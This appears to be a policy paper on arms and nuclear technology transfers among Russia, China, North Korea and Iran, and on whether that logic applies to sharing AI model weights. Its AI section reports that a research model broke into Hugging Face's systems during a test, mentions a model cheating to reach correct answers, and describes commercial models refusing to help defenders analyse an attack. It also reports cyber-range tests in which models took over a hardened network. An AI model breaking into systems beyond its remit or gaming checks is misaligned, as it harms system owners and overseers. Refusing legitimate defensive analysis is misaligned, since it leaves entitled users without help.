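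The most consequential allegation is that Russia has helped North Korea build a nuclear-powered submarine. North Korea has shown a hull of 8,700 tons, and South Korean intelligence thinks construction is in its final stages but describes Russian help only as possible. UA.News' *Putin mógł pomóc Kim Dzong Unowi w zbudowaniu pierwszej atomowej łodzi podwodnej* reports that one analyst has suggested Russia passed on two or three reactors from retired submarines, or parts of them, and that the Kremlin has denied helping. Progress on the hull doesn't by itself prove that Russia helped. In Defense News' *Experts worry about nuclear quid pro quo in Russia-North Korea alliance* (2026), John Ford of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies points out that North Korea has surprised foreign experts before with weapons it developed alone. Ford also doubts that Russian submariners are training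 North Koreans, who have little experience of operating underwater.

If Russia did help, its need for North Korean weapons and soldiers explains this at least as well as hostility to the United States does. Peter Roberts, a British defence specialist, told Parliament that Russia had already traded away its missile knowledge for them and might have only submarine secrets left to offer. On this view, North Korea can demand more because Russia needs it more. Russia may also be passing on know-how less visibly, through North Koreans working in its drone industry. The Insider's *Russia employs thousands of North Koreans to build combat drones* cites the sanctions monitors' estimate that there are as many as 25,000 of them. Some assemble attack drones based on an Iranian design. Russia gets labour and North Korea's government gets most of the wages, but the workers will also go home knowing how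 to build the drones.

Russia's help to China is easier to confirm because Vladimir Putin announced it. In October 2019 he said Russia was helping China build a system that detects missile launches. *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System* (Dahlgren, 2019) reports that China had several long-range radars at the time but no nationwide system like the Russian and American ones. Neither government has said which parts Russia provided.

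A warning system makes a surprise attack less attractive, since the country under attack can launch its own missiles before the enemy's arrive. China's satellites can now detect a long-range missile about 90 seconds after launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes, according to the Pentagon figures that Erickson (2025) summarises. The Pentagon also thinks China has loaded more than 100 missile silos, very probably to support such a counterstrike. Russia's contribution to these capabilities is unknown, but the satellites are China's own.

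The Carnegie Endowment's *Tacit Alliance* (2019) explains why Russia could share something so sensitive with a neighbour it might one day fight. In a conflict with China, Russia would fear Chinese ground troops and shorter-range missiles, so a system for spotting launches from America would matter little. Russia therefore lost almost nothing by sharing it and made life harder for the United States. Of all the non-nuclear transfers since the Cold War, this one best fits the logic of arming a rival's rival, because the technology mainly troubles the common enemy. But the paper also lists pleasing a partner and earning money as benefits, and Putin did not say which benefit decided the matter.

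### Russian and Chinese supply to Iran

The United States and Israel bombed Iran in June 2025 and again for five weeks from February 2026, until a ceasefire paused the campaign in April. Russia and China reportedly helped Iran fire at American forces, though, according to The Cipher Brief's *Moscow and Beijing’s shadow war*, neither fired at them itself.

Several American newspapers and CNN, citing anonymous officials, have reported that Russia gave Iran the locations of American warships, aircraft and radars, and satellite pictures of what Iranian strikes had hit. The strikes were more precise than in 2025 and damaged at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American bases. Russian data would explain the improvement, but Iran could also have learned from its own mistakes.

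In December 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Russian engineers were also helping Iran make a version of the RD-250, a Soviet engine designed for long-range missiles. Iran had obtained information about the engine from North Korea in 2011 but struggled to copy it, according to AND Magazine's *Russia Is Helping Iran Build An Engine That Could Reach America*. American officials have seen no Russian help with guidance or with protecting a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere, and a working missile could be years away. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that no country's help would change Iran's situation, according to Raufoglu's *Russia Helping Iran Build Missiles That Could Reach US And Europe*.

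China's alleged contribution is a smaller weapon, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile like the Stinger. *US intelligence indicates China is preparing weapons shipment to Iran* (Bertrand, Britzky and Cohen, 2026) reported in April that Beijing was about to send Iran these missiles through third countries. China denied it. *China reportedly plans to send Iran hundreds of missiles despite Trump warning* (Ynetnews, 2026) carried a July Reuters report of a planned sale of up to 400 launchers, worth as much as $70 million, with a first shipment due within weeks through Pakistan. China and Pakistan both denied that report. Even a captured missile might not show whether China supplied it, because Iran makes its own copies of Chinese designs.

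| Transfer | Evidence as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| North Korean troops to Russia | Both governments acknowledge it |
| North Korean missiles to Russia | Investigators identified wreckage |
| Russian air defences and missile data to North Korea | Separate claims by unnamed governments |
| Russian submarine technology to North Korea | Suspicion only, and the Kremlin denies it |
| Russian help with China's warning system | Putin announced it, without details |
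| Russian intelligence to Iran | Anonymous officials, in several news outlets |
| Russian help with Iran's rocket engine | Western officials, in one newspaper |
| Chinese shoulder-fired missiles to Iran | Anonymous sources, and China denies it |

The wars support part of Kroenig's 2010 claim that Russia and China might welcome an Iranian bomb because it would constrain the United States. The United States attacked Iran twice in nine months and might well have hesitated if Iran had had nuclear weapons. If the reports about targeting data are right, Russia was willing to make American intervention harder.

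But none of the reported transfers is sensitive nuclear assistance. Russia and China had also acted against an Iranian bomb, even though this somewhat strained their relations with Tehran. Both voted for United Nations sanctions in June 2010, two months before Kroenig made his claim, and both signed the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment. Russia shipped most of Iran's enriched uranium out of the country that year and offered to take more in 2025, which suggests that it did not want Iran to have a bomb.

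Kroenig could answer that a state may hope for an outcome without taking the risk of bringing it about. That is fair, but it makes the claim very hard to disprove and leaves out how much Russia and China have to lose in the region. He described Iran as distant from both, yet Russia and Iran share the Caspian Sea. Moscow also limits arms deliveries to Tehran because it considers its relations with Israel and the Gulf states and needs many of its weapons for the war in Ukraine, according to the *Le Monde* reporting in UNN's *Russia is helping Iran in its confrontation with the US and Israel*. Marten (2026) argues in *Russia's Partnership With Iran* that Putin may have good reasons to scale the cooperation back. China relies heavily on Iranian oil, and one of CNN's sources said that Beijing saw no strategic value in openly joining a war Iran could not win. A $70 million sale would be trivial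 for China, so keeping a friendly oil supplier is a likelier motive than profit.

The rocket engine is the best evidence for Kroenig's argument. Iran can already hit Israel, its neighbours and southern Russia without an intercontinental missile. If Russia is helping with the engine, it has again chosen a technology that increases the danger to the United States much more than the danger to itself. An intercontinental missile also makes little military sense without a nuclear warhead, so Russian help would suggest that Moscow could tolerate an Iranian bomb, though not that it wants one. On present evidence, Russia and China gain from an Iran that can hurt American forces, and both have preferred to get that benefit without Iran having the bomb.

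### Ageing, upkeep and recovery

| Technology | How fast does it age? | Does it need the supplier? | Can the supplier recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics for China | Quickly, as opposing aircraft improve | Yes, for installation and spare parts | No, but it can stop deliveries |
| Stingers | Over some years, as parts decay and pilots adapt | Hardly, after training | Only by buying them back |
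| Targeting data for Iran | Within hours or days, for ships and aircraft | Constantly | No need, since it can simply stop |
| Warning system for China | Slowly | At first, and perhaps still | No, once Chinese engineers know the work |
| Rocket engine design | Very slowly | Until Iran can build it alone | No |

How fast a military technology loses its value depends largely on whether the other side can adapt to it. A fighter's radar has to work against newer aircraft and jammers, so a 1986 design soon lost its value. The RD-250 rocket engine dates from the 1960s but is still worth having, because the distance a missile must cover from Iran to America has not changed. Fission bombs also age slowly, because no defence has made even the oldest designs harmless.

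Recipients that rely on a supplier for upkeep remain under its control after delivery, so they try to end that dependence. China asked for the means to make avionics, and Iran reportedly wants to build engines instead of buying them. A supplier that agrees gets a more grateful customer but can no longer withdraw its help. The United States could still halt deliveries to China in 1989, but it lost its control in Afghanistan as soon as the fighters had learned to fire the missiles.

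Targeting data is the easiest help to withdraw, which makes it useful in bargaining. Ruslan Suleimanov, an expert whom *Le Monde* consulted, thinks the Kremlin uses its support for Iran to warn Washington against sending more weapons to Ukraine. The warning works only because Russia could stop the help if Washington agreed to hold back those weapons. Russia could not take back an engine design once Iranian engineers knew how to build it.

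## What stops suppliers, and what can the leading power do?

Kroenig found only fourteen supplier-recipient pairs for sensitive nuclear assistance in fifty years, though far more pairs of states had an enemy in common. A shortage of customers explains part of the gap. By 2014, according to Gheorghe, only 24 states had ever sought nuclear weapons or the means to make them at short notice. Few countries could supply the technology, either. But some that could have supplied it chose not to sell, or signed contracts and then dropped them, partly out of caution and partly under pressure.

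### The supplier's own caution

The Soviet Union became a more careful supplier after China tested a bomb in 1964. In March 1967 Romania's prime minister told Soviet leaders that his country had no plans for nuclear weapons because it could not build them, but that it probably would if it could. That December Moscow offered Romania a power reactor if it bought Soviet fuel and returned the used fuel with the plutonium still inside, but Romania looked to Western suppliers instead.

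Other suppliers have tried to keep similar control over their customers. American nuclear cooperation agreements forbid the recipient to enrich, reprocess or retransfer American-supplied material without American consent, as New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains. Since 2010 Russia has offered to build, own and operate reactors in the customer's country. These terms make retransfer less likely, but they work best for things an inspector can count and less well for skills, because an engineer who has learned to run a plant can teach others.

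Competition can still push a supplier to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology along with reactors. West Germany won a large reactor contract from Brazil in 1975 by including both technologies, which American firms could not offer.

Kroenig also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to give sensitive assistance, according to Good Authority. France, China and Pakistan account for eleven of his fourteen pairs, and none of the three belonged to the treaty when the help began. This pattern doesn't prove the treaty restrained its members, because a government that wants to export freely has good reason not to join.

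### Three French contracts

In the 1970s France agreed to help South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan with reprocessing, and the United States tried to stop all three projects.

South Korea became interested in nuclear weapons because it feared losing American protection. In 1969 President Nixon told allies to do more for their own defence and began to reduce American forces abroad. President Park Chung-hee responded by seeking at least the ability to build a bomb quickly. He approached France for a reprocessing plant and Canada for reactors that would produce used fuel suitable for reprocessing.

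American officials first offered a reprocessing centre that several countries would share. The South Koreans were enthusiastic because they hoped to play this offer off against the French one, so Washington turned to the sellers. France agreed to withdraw if compensated. Canada threatened to withhold the reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. The United States also threatened to withhold funding for reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. That May the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned that a weapons programme would make the United States review the whole relationship. A new president, Chun Doo-hwan, abandoned what remained of the effort by 1981.

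Reprocessing has civilian uses, which may have made it easier for Park to give way. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that governments caught seeking a bomb are more likely to comply if they can deny that they ever wanted one. Park could give up a fuel plant without admitting to his own public that he had sought a bomb.

Taiwan took longer to stop. Washington blocked its purchase of a West German reprocessing plant in 1973, but Taiwanese scientists built a small reprocessing laboratory, and Kroenig dates French help from 1975. Under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing, and the United States then made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States with evidence that weapons work had continued despite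 the promise. Washington then forced Taiwan to close the research reactor.

The United States stopped a French contract to build a plutonium plant in Pakistan, but Pakistan still got the bomb. France had agreed in 1974 to build the plant at Chashma. In 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered Pakistan attack aircraft if it gave up the plant, and Bhutto refused. France later proposed a new design that would not yield pure plutonium, but Pakistan rejected it, and France pulled out in 1978. By then the French firm had handed over most of the drawings, and Khan was building centrifuges from stolen designs.

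France gave way in the South Korean and Pakistani cases, so its conduct can't explain why the results differed. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their survival and had no other protector. Pakistan had already lost American arms supplies during one war with India, and it had Khan's centrifuges and China's support.

### A cartel of suppliers

India's nuclear test of May 1974 convinced American officials that pressing one seller at a time was not enough. Gheorghe shows that India had bargained by telling the Americans what terms the Soviet Union was offering and letting the British know that other governments were interested. Britain provided a reactor design that India preferred to the French one. Canada and the United States worked together on a larger reactor, which used heavy water supplied by the Americans and produced the plutonium for the test. An American company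 also helped design India's reprocessing plant.

Each supplier could reasonably argue that refusing would only give the contract to a competitor. A cartel is meant to remove that excuse by making all suppliers adopt the same conditions.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 with private meetings in London. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved quickly, while France and West Germany joined only after pressure from Washington and Moscow. In January 1976 the members adopted guidelines that required safeguards on exports (inspections and accounting to detect military use) but asked only for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. West Germany went ahead with its Brazilian contract. But France announced in December 1976 that it would export no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in June 1977.

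The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Its members agreed to supply reactors only to states that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, including sites those states had built themselves. Gheorghe credits the group with reducing sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to a few, mostly between states that already had it.

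The leading power has also bent these rules. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials wanted reactor sales and a partner in Asia against a rising China. With imported fuel, India could use its own uranium for military purposes if it chose. The exemption also gave China an argument for treating Pakistan just as leniently.

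### Why pressure on China failed

In 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and within weeks Defence Secretary Harold Brown was in Beijing discussing with Deng Xiaoping how to strengthen Pakistan. Brown told Deng that the United States still objected to the nuclear programme, but "we will now set that aside for the time being". The historian Hal Brands quotes the remark in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, as evidence that American opposition was less constant than some scholars think. Soon after the meeting, Deng's government gave Pakistan a bomb design and the uranium for it.

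China had little to lose in the early 1980s. It received no American protection that Washington could threaten to withdraw, and it had joined neither the treaty nor the suppliers' group.

Pressure worked better once China wanted something from the United States. In 1995, a Chinese state company sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 centrifuge magnets. The United States held up export financing for projects in China, and in May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear plants that were closed to inspectors. In 1997, it promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. In return, President Clinton brought into force the civilian nuclear trade agreement the two governments had signed in 1985, though Pakistan already had its bomb by then.

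China joined the suppliers' group in 2004 but has continued to sell Pakistan power reactors. Gheorghe considers these sales a breach of the group's rule against supplying states outside the treaty, while China says earlier contracts cover them. The reactors are open to inspection, so they contribute far less to Pakistan's arsenal than China's earlier help did.

### Three explanations for the slow spread

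*Superpower collusion.* In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the two superpowers agreed to work together to keep other states from getting the bomb. Most states will do without it if they get civilian technology in return and can trust that their neighbours won't get a bomb either. The few that refuse have to be coerced, and Coe and Vaynman contend that the superpowers could manage this only because most states complied voluntarily. Each superpower also needed the other to take part. If Washington alone had put pressure on its allies, Moscow could have exploited their resentment. Both had learned from the French and Chinese bombs how much trouble a nuclear-armed ally could cause.

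The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in the same review forum as Brands, thinks Coe and Vaynman underrate the importance of the wider Cold War. He puts more weight on Soviet fear of a West German bomb and on the superpowers' interest in a stable Europe once each could destroy the other.

Writing about the nuclear market, Gheorghe agrees that the superpowers had to cooperate, but expects them to do so only when their rivalry is mild. A cartel is easiest to run for a single dominant power and hardest for several great powers.

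From 1976, Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology outside agreed safeguards. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions deters the most vulnerable countries from ever starting a weapons programme. On this view, the United States ends up punishing only the countries that can bear it, which would explain why sanctions have rarely stopped a programme.

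An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States and decide not to try. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Someone who studied only the sanctions imposed would count one success in five, even though the policy had stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

According to Brown University's Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. The treaty, the suppliers' group and the sanctions laws could each explain this drop, because all three date from the same decade. Individual cases are more useful for telling their effects apart.

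Romania fits the collusion theory poorly. It was a Soviet ally whose nuclear programme Moscow was trying to limit, so under the theory American officials should have helped Moscow. Instead, an American company sold Romania a research reactor in 1974, and two years later the United States was negotiating to supply "hot cells", shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from used fuel. Canada was so eager to sell Romania power reactors that the head of its nuclear company asked whether it was "that desperate".

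Romania, which Gheorghe cites as evidence for the market theory, supports only part of it. Suppliers did compete for Romania's business, but France sold it the hot cells in 1978, two years after the suppliers adopted their guidelines, and Romanian scientists used the cells to extract plutonium in 1985. Romania gave up its nuclear ambitions only after a revolution overthrew its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and the new government might have done so even without a cartel. South Korea also fits the theory imperfectly. It began to back down in the same month the suppliers adopted their guidelines, after American threats and a promise to compensate France.

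The early 1980s are harder for the market theory to explain. Soviet-American relations were as bad as they had been for twenty years, so by that theory controls should have loosened. But the nuclear expert Mark Hibbs, whom Gheorghe quotes, says that the two countries ran the suppliers' group together throughout the Cold War. Gheorghe avoids the difficulty by classing all of 1975 to 1990 as a period of mild rivalry. Coe and Vaynman's theory accounts for the cooperation more naturally, although it does not easily explain American tolerance of Pakistan's nuclear program.

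Miller's theory best explains which countries gave up their nuclear weapons programs and which continued. South Korea and Taiwan depended heavily on the United States and stopped, while Pakistan and North Korea depended on it less and kept going. The theory explains less well why Poland and East Germany never tried to build a bomb, since they had little to fear from American sanctions and the obvious reason is Soviet control.

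The sanctions theory also explains more about recipients than about suppliers. The American laws covered countries that delivered the technology as well as those that received it, but France, West Germany and China had no American aid to lose. To stop them, Washington had to offer compensation, trade or membership of a club. The South Korean case suggests that pressure on recipients and pressure on suppliers depend on each other, since threats against Seoul would have achieved less if France had still been willing to sell.

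### With two competing leading powers

| Explanation | Prediction for two competing leading powers |
|---|---|
| Superpower collusion | Transfers stay rare as long as both fear new nuclear states more than they want to hurt each other |
| Nuclear market | Transfers stay rare if the rivalry is mild and increase steeply if it is intense |
| Threat of sanctions | The threat weakens, because states that lose one power's support can turn to the other |

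The collusion theory gives some reason for hope about the United States and China. Carnegie Endowment (2017) judged that China and Russia both benefit from the existing nuclear order and don't want their customers to build weapons, though it doubted that they put enough effort into safety and security. China would also dislike a South Korean or Japanese bomb at least as much as the United States would. But the United States has less reason to object, because the most likely new nuclear states in Asia are its allies, and a future American government might decide that their bombs would be mainly China's problem.

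Gheorghe is more pessimistic about proliferation, partly because she counts Russia as a third great power. She predicted in 2019 that Saudi Arabia would use lenient Chinese terms to bargain down American and Russian conditions. No state has openly become a nuclear power since North Korea in 2006, but this is only weak evidence against her forecast because a new programme can easily take ten years.

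More evidence suggests that American sanctions are losing force. Anderson, Bell and Tretter note in *The End of Inhibition?* (2023) that by 2022 Iran was selling China more oil than in 2017, when no American sanctions applied. The United States had supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors started since 2000, while Russia and China together had supplied 19. In 2014 the United States had to accept a non-binding promise from Vietnam not to enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were ready to sell reactors on easier terms.

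This loss of market share also affects enforcement. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller argues that a civilian nuclear industry makes a secret weapons programme easier for foreign intelligence to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. He finds that states with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. Supplying reactors can therefore give a country leverage over its customers, but that leverage increasingly belongs to Russia and China, which might not use it to prevent proliferation.

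Washington has also weakened its own threats by punishing states that gave way, because a government that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply. Miller cites Libya and Iran in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its leader. Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear agreement when the United States left it in 2018 and restored sanctions.

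It is also unclear whether the United States would carry out the threat against a friend. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2023 that the United States had not had to sanction a partner's government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. South Korea would be a much harder case, because sanctions would hurt an ally whose help the United States wants against China.

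### Protection instead of a bomb

The leading power can also make a transfer unnecessary by protecting the would-be recipient itself. If Kroenig's theory is right, a protected state is less likely to become a supplier too. But a promise of protection is hard to make believable, and Park lost faith in it when American troops began to leave.

Stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory makes the promise to defend it more visible. The political scientist Todd Sechser has studied this as an alternative to proliferation, because the ally gains some deterrence while the supplier keeps control of the weapons. But the extra deterrence may be small. In *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser found that states allied with a nuclear power were less likely to be attacked, and that stationing the weapons on their soil added no measurable protection.

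Stationing nuclear weapons in another country does not reliably stop the host from wanting its own, because the host knows that the supplier can withdraw them. The United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea from 1958 to 1991 and in Taiwan until 1974, and both began their own nuclear weapons programmes while the American weapons were there.

The leading power also has to offer more to reassure an ally as the ally's enemy grows stronger. In April 2023, with North Korea able to strike American cities, the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters and more frequent visits by American forces such as missile submarines. In return, South Korea only repeated its existing promise not to build a bomb. Anderson and colleagues describe this as Washington having to give more for the same result.

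### Locks for a rival's weapons

A country that stations weapons abroad risks someone else using them. In late 1960, members of Congress visiting bases in Europe saw a single American sentry guarding West German aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered *permissive action links* for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

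The United States then wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities. American officials explained the idea to the Soviets but didn't hand over the designs, and a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, described it in a public speech in December 1962. After the Cold War, the United States paid to make Russian warheads safer in storage and transport.

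The United States was less willing to share the locks with other countries. Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in them in the 1990s, but Washington refused. After the attacks of September 2001, it spent up to $100 million on training and equipment, such as fences and detectors, to help Pakistan guard its arsenal, but withheld the locks. American lawyers thought that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade sharing them with a state it does not recognise as a nuclear power. Pakistani officials also objected, because they suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons.

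In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these cases and argues that whether one country helps another depends largely on how complicated the technology is. The principle of a coded lock is simple to explain, and Soviet engineers could work out the rest. Later locks sit deep inside the warhead. To help another country install them, American engineers would have to discuss how both countries' weapons work, which they will do only with people they trust after years of contact. American and Russian laboratories built up such contacts in the 1990s. American and Chinese laboratories began to, but accusations of Chinese spying ended the exchanges in 1999.

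Giving a rival locks for its weapons might make its arsenal harder to destroy, even if the locks work perfectly. A government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons over more bases and keep more of them ready to fire. A leading power that hopes to destroy those weapons in a war therefore has a reason to refuse to share the locks. This matters less if the rival's arsenal could survive an attack anyway, as the Soviet one increasingly could during the 1960s.

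American and Chinese specialists now have little contact. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since stopped official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts met there unofficially in July 2026. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of the locks to AI, and warns that technical safety help could also make Chinese systems more capable. It suggests that the two countries instead discuss risk management and incident reporting. By Ding's reasoning, those subjects should also be easier to start with, because neither side has to show the other how its systems work.

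## Does the logic of nuclear assistance carry over to AI models?

A few nuclear bombs of an old design can deter a country that has thousands of modern ones, but a year-old AI model gives its owner no comparable protection, because the leading power has a better one. The value of the rival's loss (V in the decision rule) therefore depends on what a state can still do to the leading power with an older model.

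### What an older model can do to the leading power

*Cyber attack.* The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, found a large difference between one generation of models and the next in a test of hacking ability. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and told several OpenAI models to take control of the company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

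Real attackers would probably have a harder time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the older model had the same task and made no progress.

Many networks are easier to break into than Zero Energy. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI's page of findings, *Open-weight models*, describes a more worrying result. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for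 about $1,000 each, when the fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

A state with an older model can hurt people and companies in the leading power, but that falls well short of deterrence. A government can test a bomb in public and the threat remains, but if it demonstrates the software flaw it plans to exploit, the other side will fix it. The leading power can also use its better model to look for flaws first. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders before any general release. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026).

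A state with strong cyber defences is harder to spy on or sabotage, so the leading power loses some freedom of action, much as it does when a state gets a nuclear bomb. An older AI model can help a state build these defences, but the Zero Energy result suggests that a network that resists one generation of models can be breached by the next. The older model protects best against other states that also lack the newest models.

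Cheap drones make it more dangerous to send forces into another country, which is close to the harm Kroenig had in mind. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites American army studies on how drones helped Ukraine against a larger and better-equipped enemy, an advantage that shrank once both sides had them. Drones need factories, parts and operators. The software that guides one to a target can probably be much simpler than a leading language model, so a supplier would help more by sending motors and cameras than by sending a model.

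*Economic independence.* A country that runs its own copy of a model keeps it even if the leading power tells its companies to cut off foreign customers. The country may also save money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models.

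An incident in July 2026 shows how this independence can help. During an internal test at OpenAI, a research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack through their APIs, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the staff finished the analysis with their own copy of GLM-5.2. Because they ran the model themselves, no provider could refuse them.

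An older model in the hands of any single recipient therefore constrains the leading power much less than a bomb would. The economic effect is probably the most dependable, because it doesn't require an attack, and it grows with the number of recipients.

### Copies, age and chips

France had to send engineers and equipment to Israel, and each centrifuge that Pakistan shipped abroad left it with one fewer at home. A supplier of model weights gives up nothing physical and can supply a hundred states as easily as one, so it lacks one of the ordinary reasons for choosing recipients carefully.

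A supplier that publishes a model's weights gives them to the leading power too, whereas nuclear suppliers never had to give their rival a working copy of the weapon. If the leading power's own model is better, it gains little from the published model itself, but its engineers can study the weights for useful methods. They can also run the model to find out which attacks recipients can now make, and prepare for them.

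Models also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks about 55 per cent as long, and a model seven months behind about 36 per cent. Two models released that spring exceeded the trend, so the gap may now be larger.

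Because models age quickly, a gift of weights loses much of its military value within a year, so the supplier has to keep giving. It cannot take back an old model, but it can withhold the next one. A recipient that wants to stay near the frontier therefore has a reason to remain friendly that a recipient with a working bomb design lacks. A model is also useful the day it arrives, whereas France waited years for its nuclear assistance to Israel to produce a result.

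Running a large model takes chips that some recipients don't have. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended at least 64 linked AI chips to run it, so, as Commey observes, many users who can download it are far from being able to use it. Smaller models partly solve the problem. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card reach the performance of the leading models within a year. Poorer recipients therefore get the capability eventually, but by then the leading power has better models.

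### Secret transfer, API access and open release

| | Secret transfer of weights to one state | API access for a group of states | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can the supplier exclude? | Everyone else, until retransfer | Anyone outside the group | Nobody |
| Can the supplier stop later use? | No | Yes | No |
| Who provides the compute? | The recipient | The supplier | Each user |
| Can the supplier see misuse? | No | Largely | No |
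| Does the leading power know? | Perhaps not | Probably | Yes |

Secretly transferring a model's weights is the closest equivalent to sensitive nuclear assistance. Its main advantage over publishing them is surprise, since the leading power cannot test a model it doesn't know the recipient has. But the secret may not last, because weights are easier to pass on unnoticed than a reprocessing plant. An official with access could copy them onto a few drives, and if a copy reached a careless third party, the weights could become public.

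API access gives the supplier the most control, including the power to cut off a government that changes sides. Recipients know this, and may see little benefit in replacing dependence on the leading power with dependence on its rival. The supplier also has to run the model for everyone, which is expensive for a state or company short of chips. If it publishes the model instead, users bear that expense. A supplier with good models and too few chips therefore has a reason to publish even if it doesn't want to spread the technology widely.

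The risk of punishment (p × C) also differs. When a state is caught making a secret transfer, the secrecy shows that it expected trouble. Publishing model weights cannot be hidden, but the United States would find it awkward to treat publication itself as hostile because American companies such as Meta and OpenAI have also published weights.

### Could the leading power buy the recipient off?

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines when a leader in AI could persuade a state behind it to stop competing. Its model has two states and many rounds. In each round, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later round.

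The leader can also share knowledge. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager examine, the lagging state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the lagging state one older discovery, which keeps the gap between them the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both return to racing permanently.

Whether the bargain holds depends on the size of the gap between the two states. If ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, a state that is far enough behind will stop competing, in some cases without being offered anything. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If ordinary advances are worth more and the prize for the breakthrough is large, they find a "Goldilocks" effect, in which the gap must be neither too small nor too big. In one of their numerical examples, the bargain works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. With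 a gap of one, the state behind would rather try to overtake. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries.

In this model, money doesn't work as well as technology for persuading the other state to stop racing. If the leader paid it to stop, the gap would widen until the leader no longer had any reason to pay. The other state would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the other state close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats.

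Stafford and Trager did not include an outside supplier, but their example suggests how one might affect the race. If a third state gave the trailing state an AI model that cut its gap with the leader from three discoveries to two, the leader would then have a reason to offer it a bargain. The recipient would gain technology from both the supplier and the leader and might then stop competing, much as a nuclear recipient might trade its programme for a settlement with the leading power.

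This is a guess from a model with only two players. The model also counts discoveries in equal units, which nobody knows how to do for real AI research, so a gap of two discoveries can't be converted into a lag of, say, six months.

### When publishing helps the publisher

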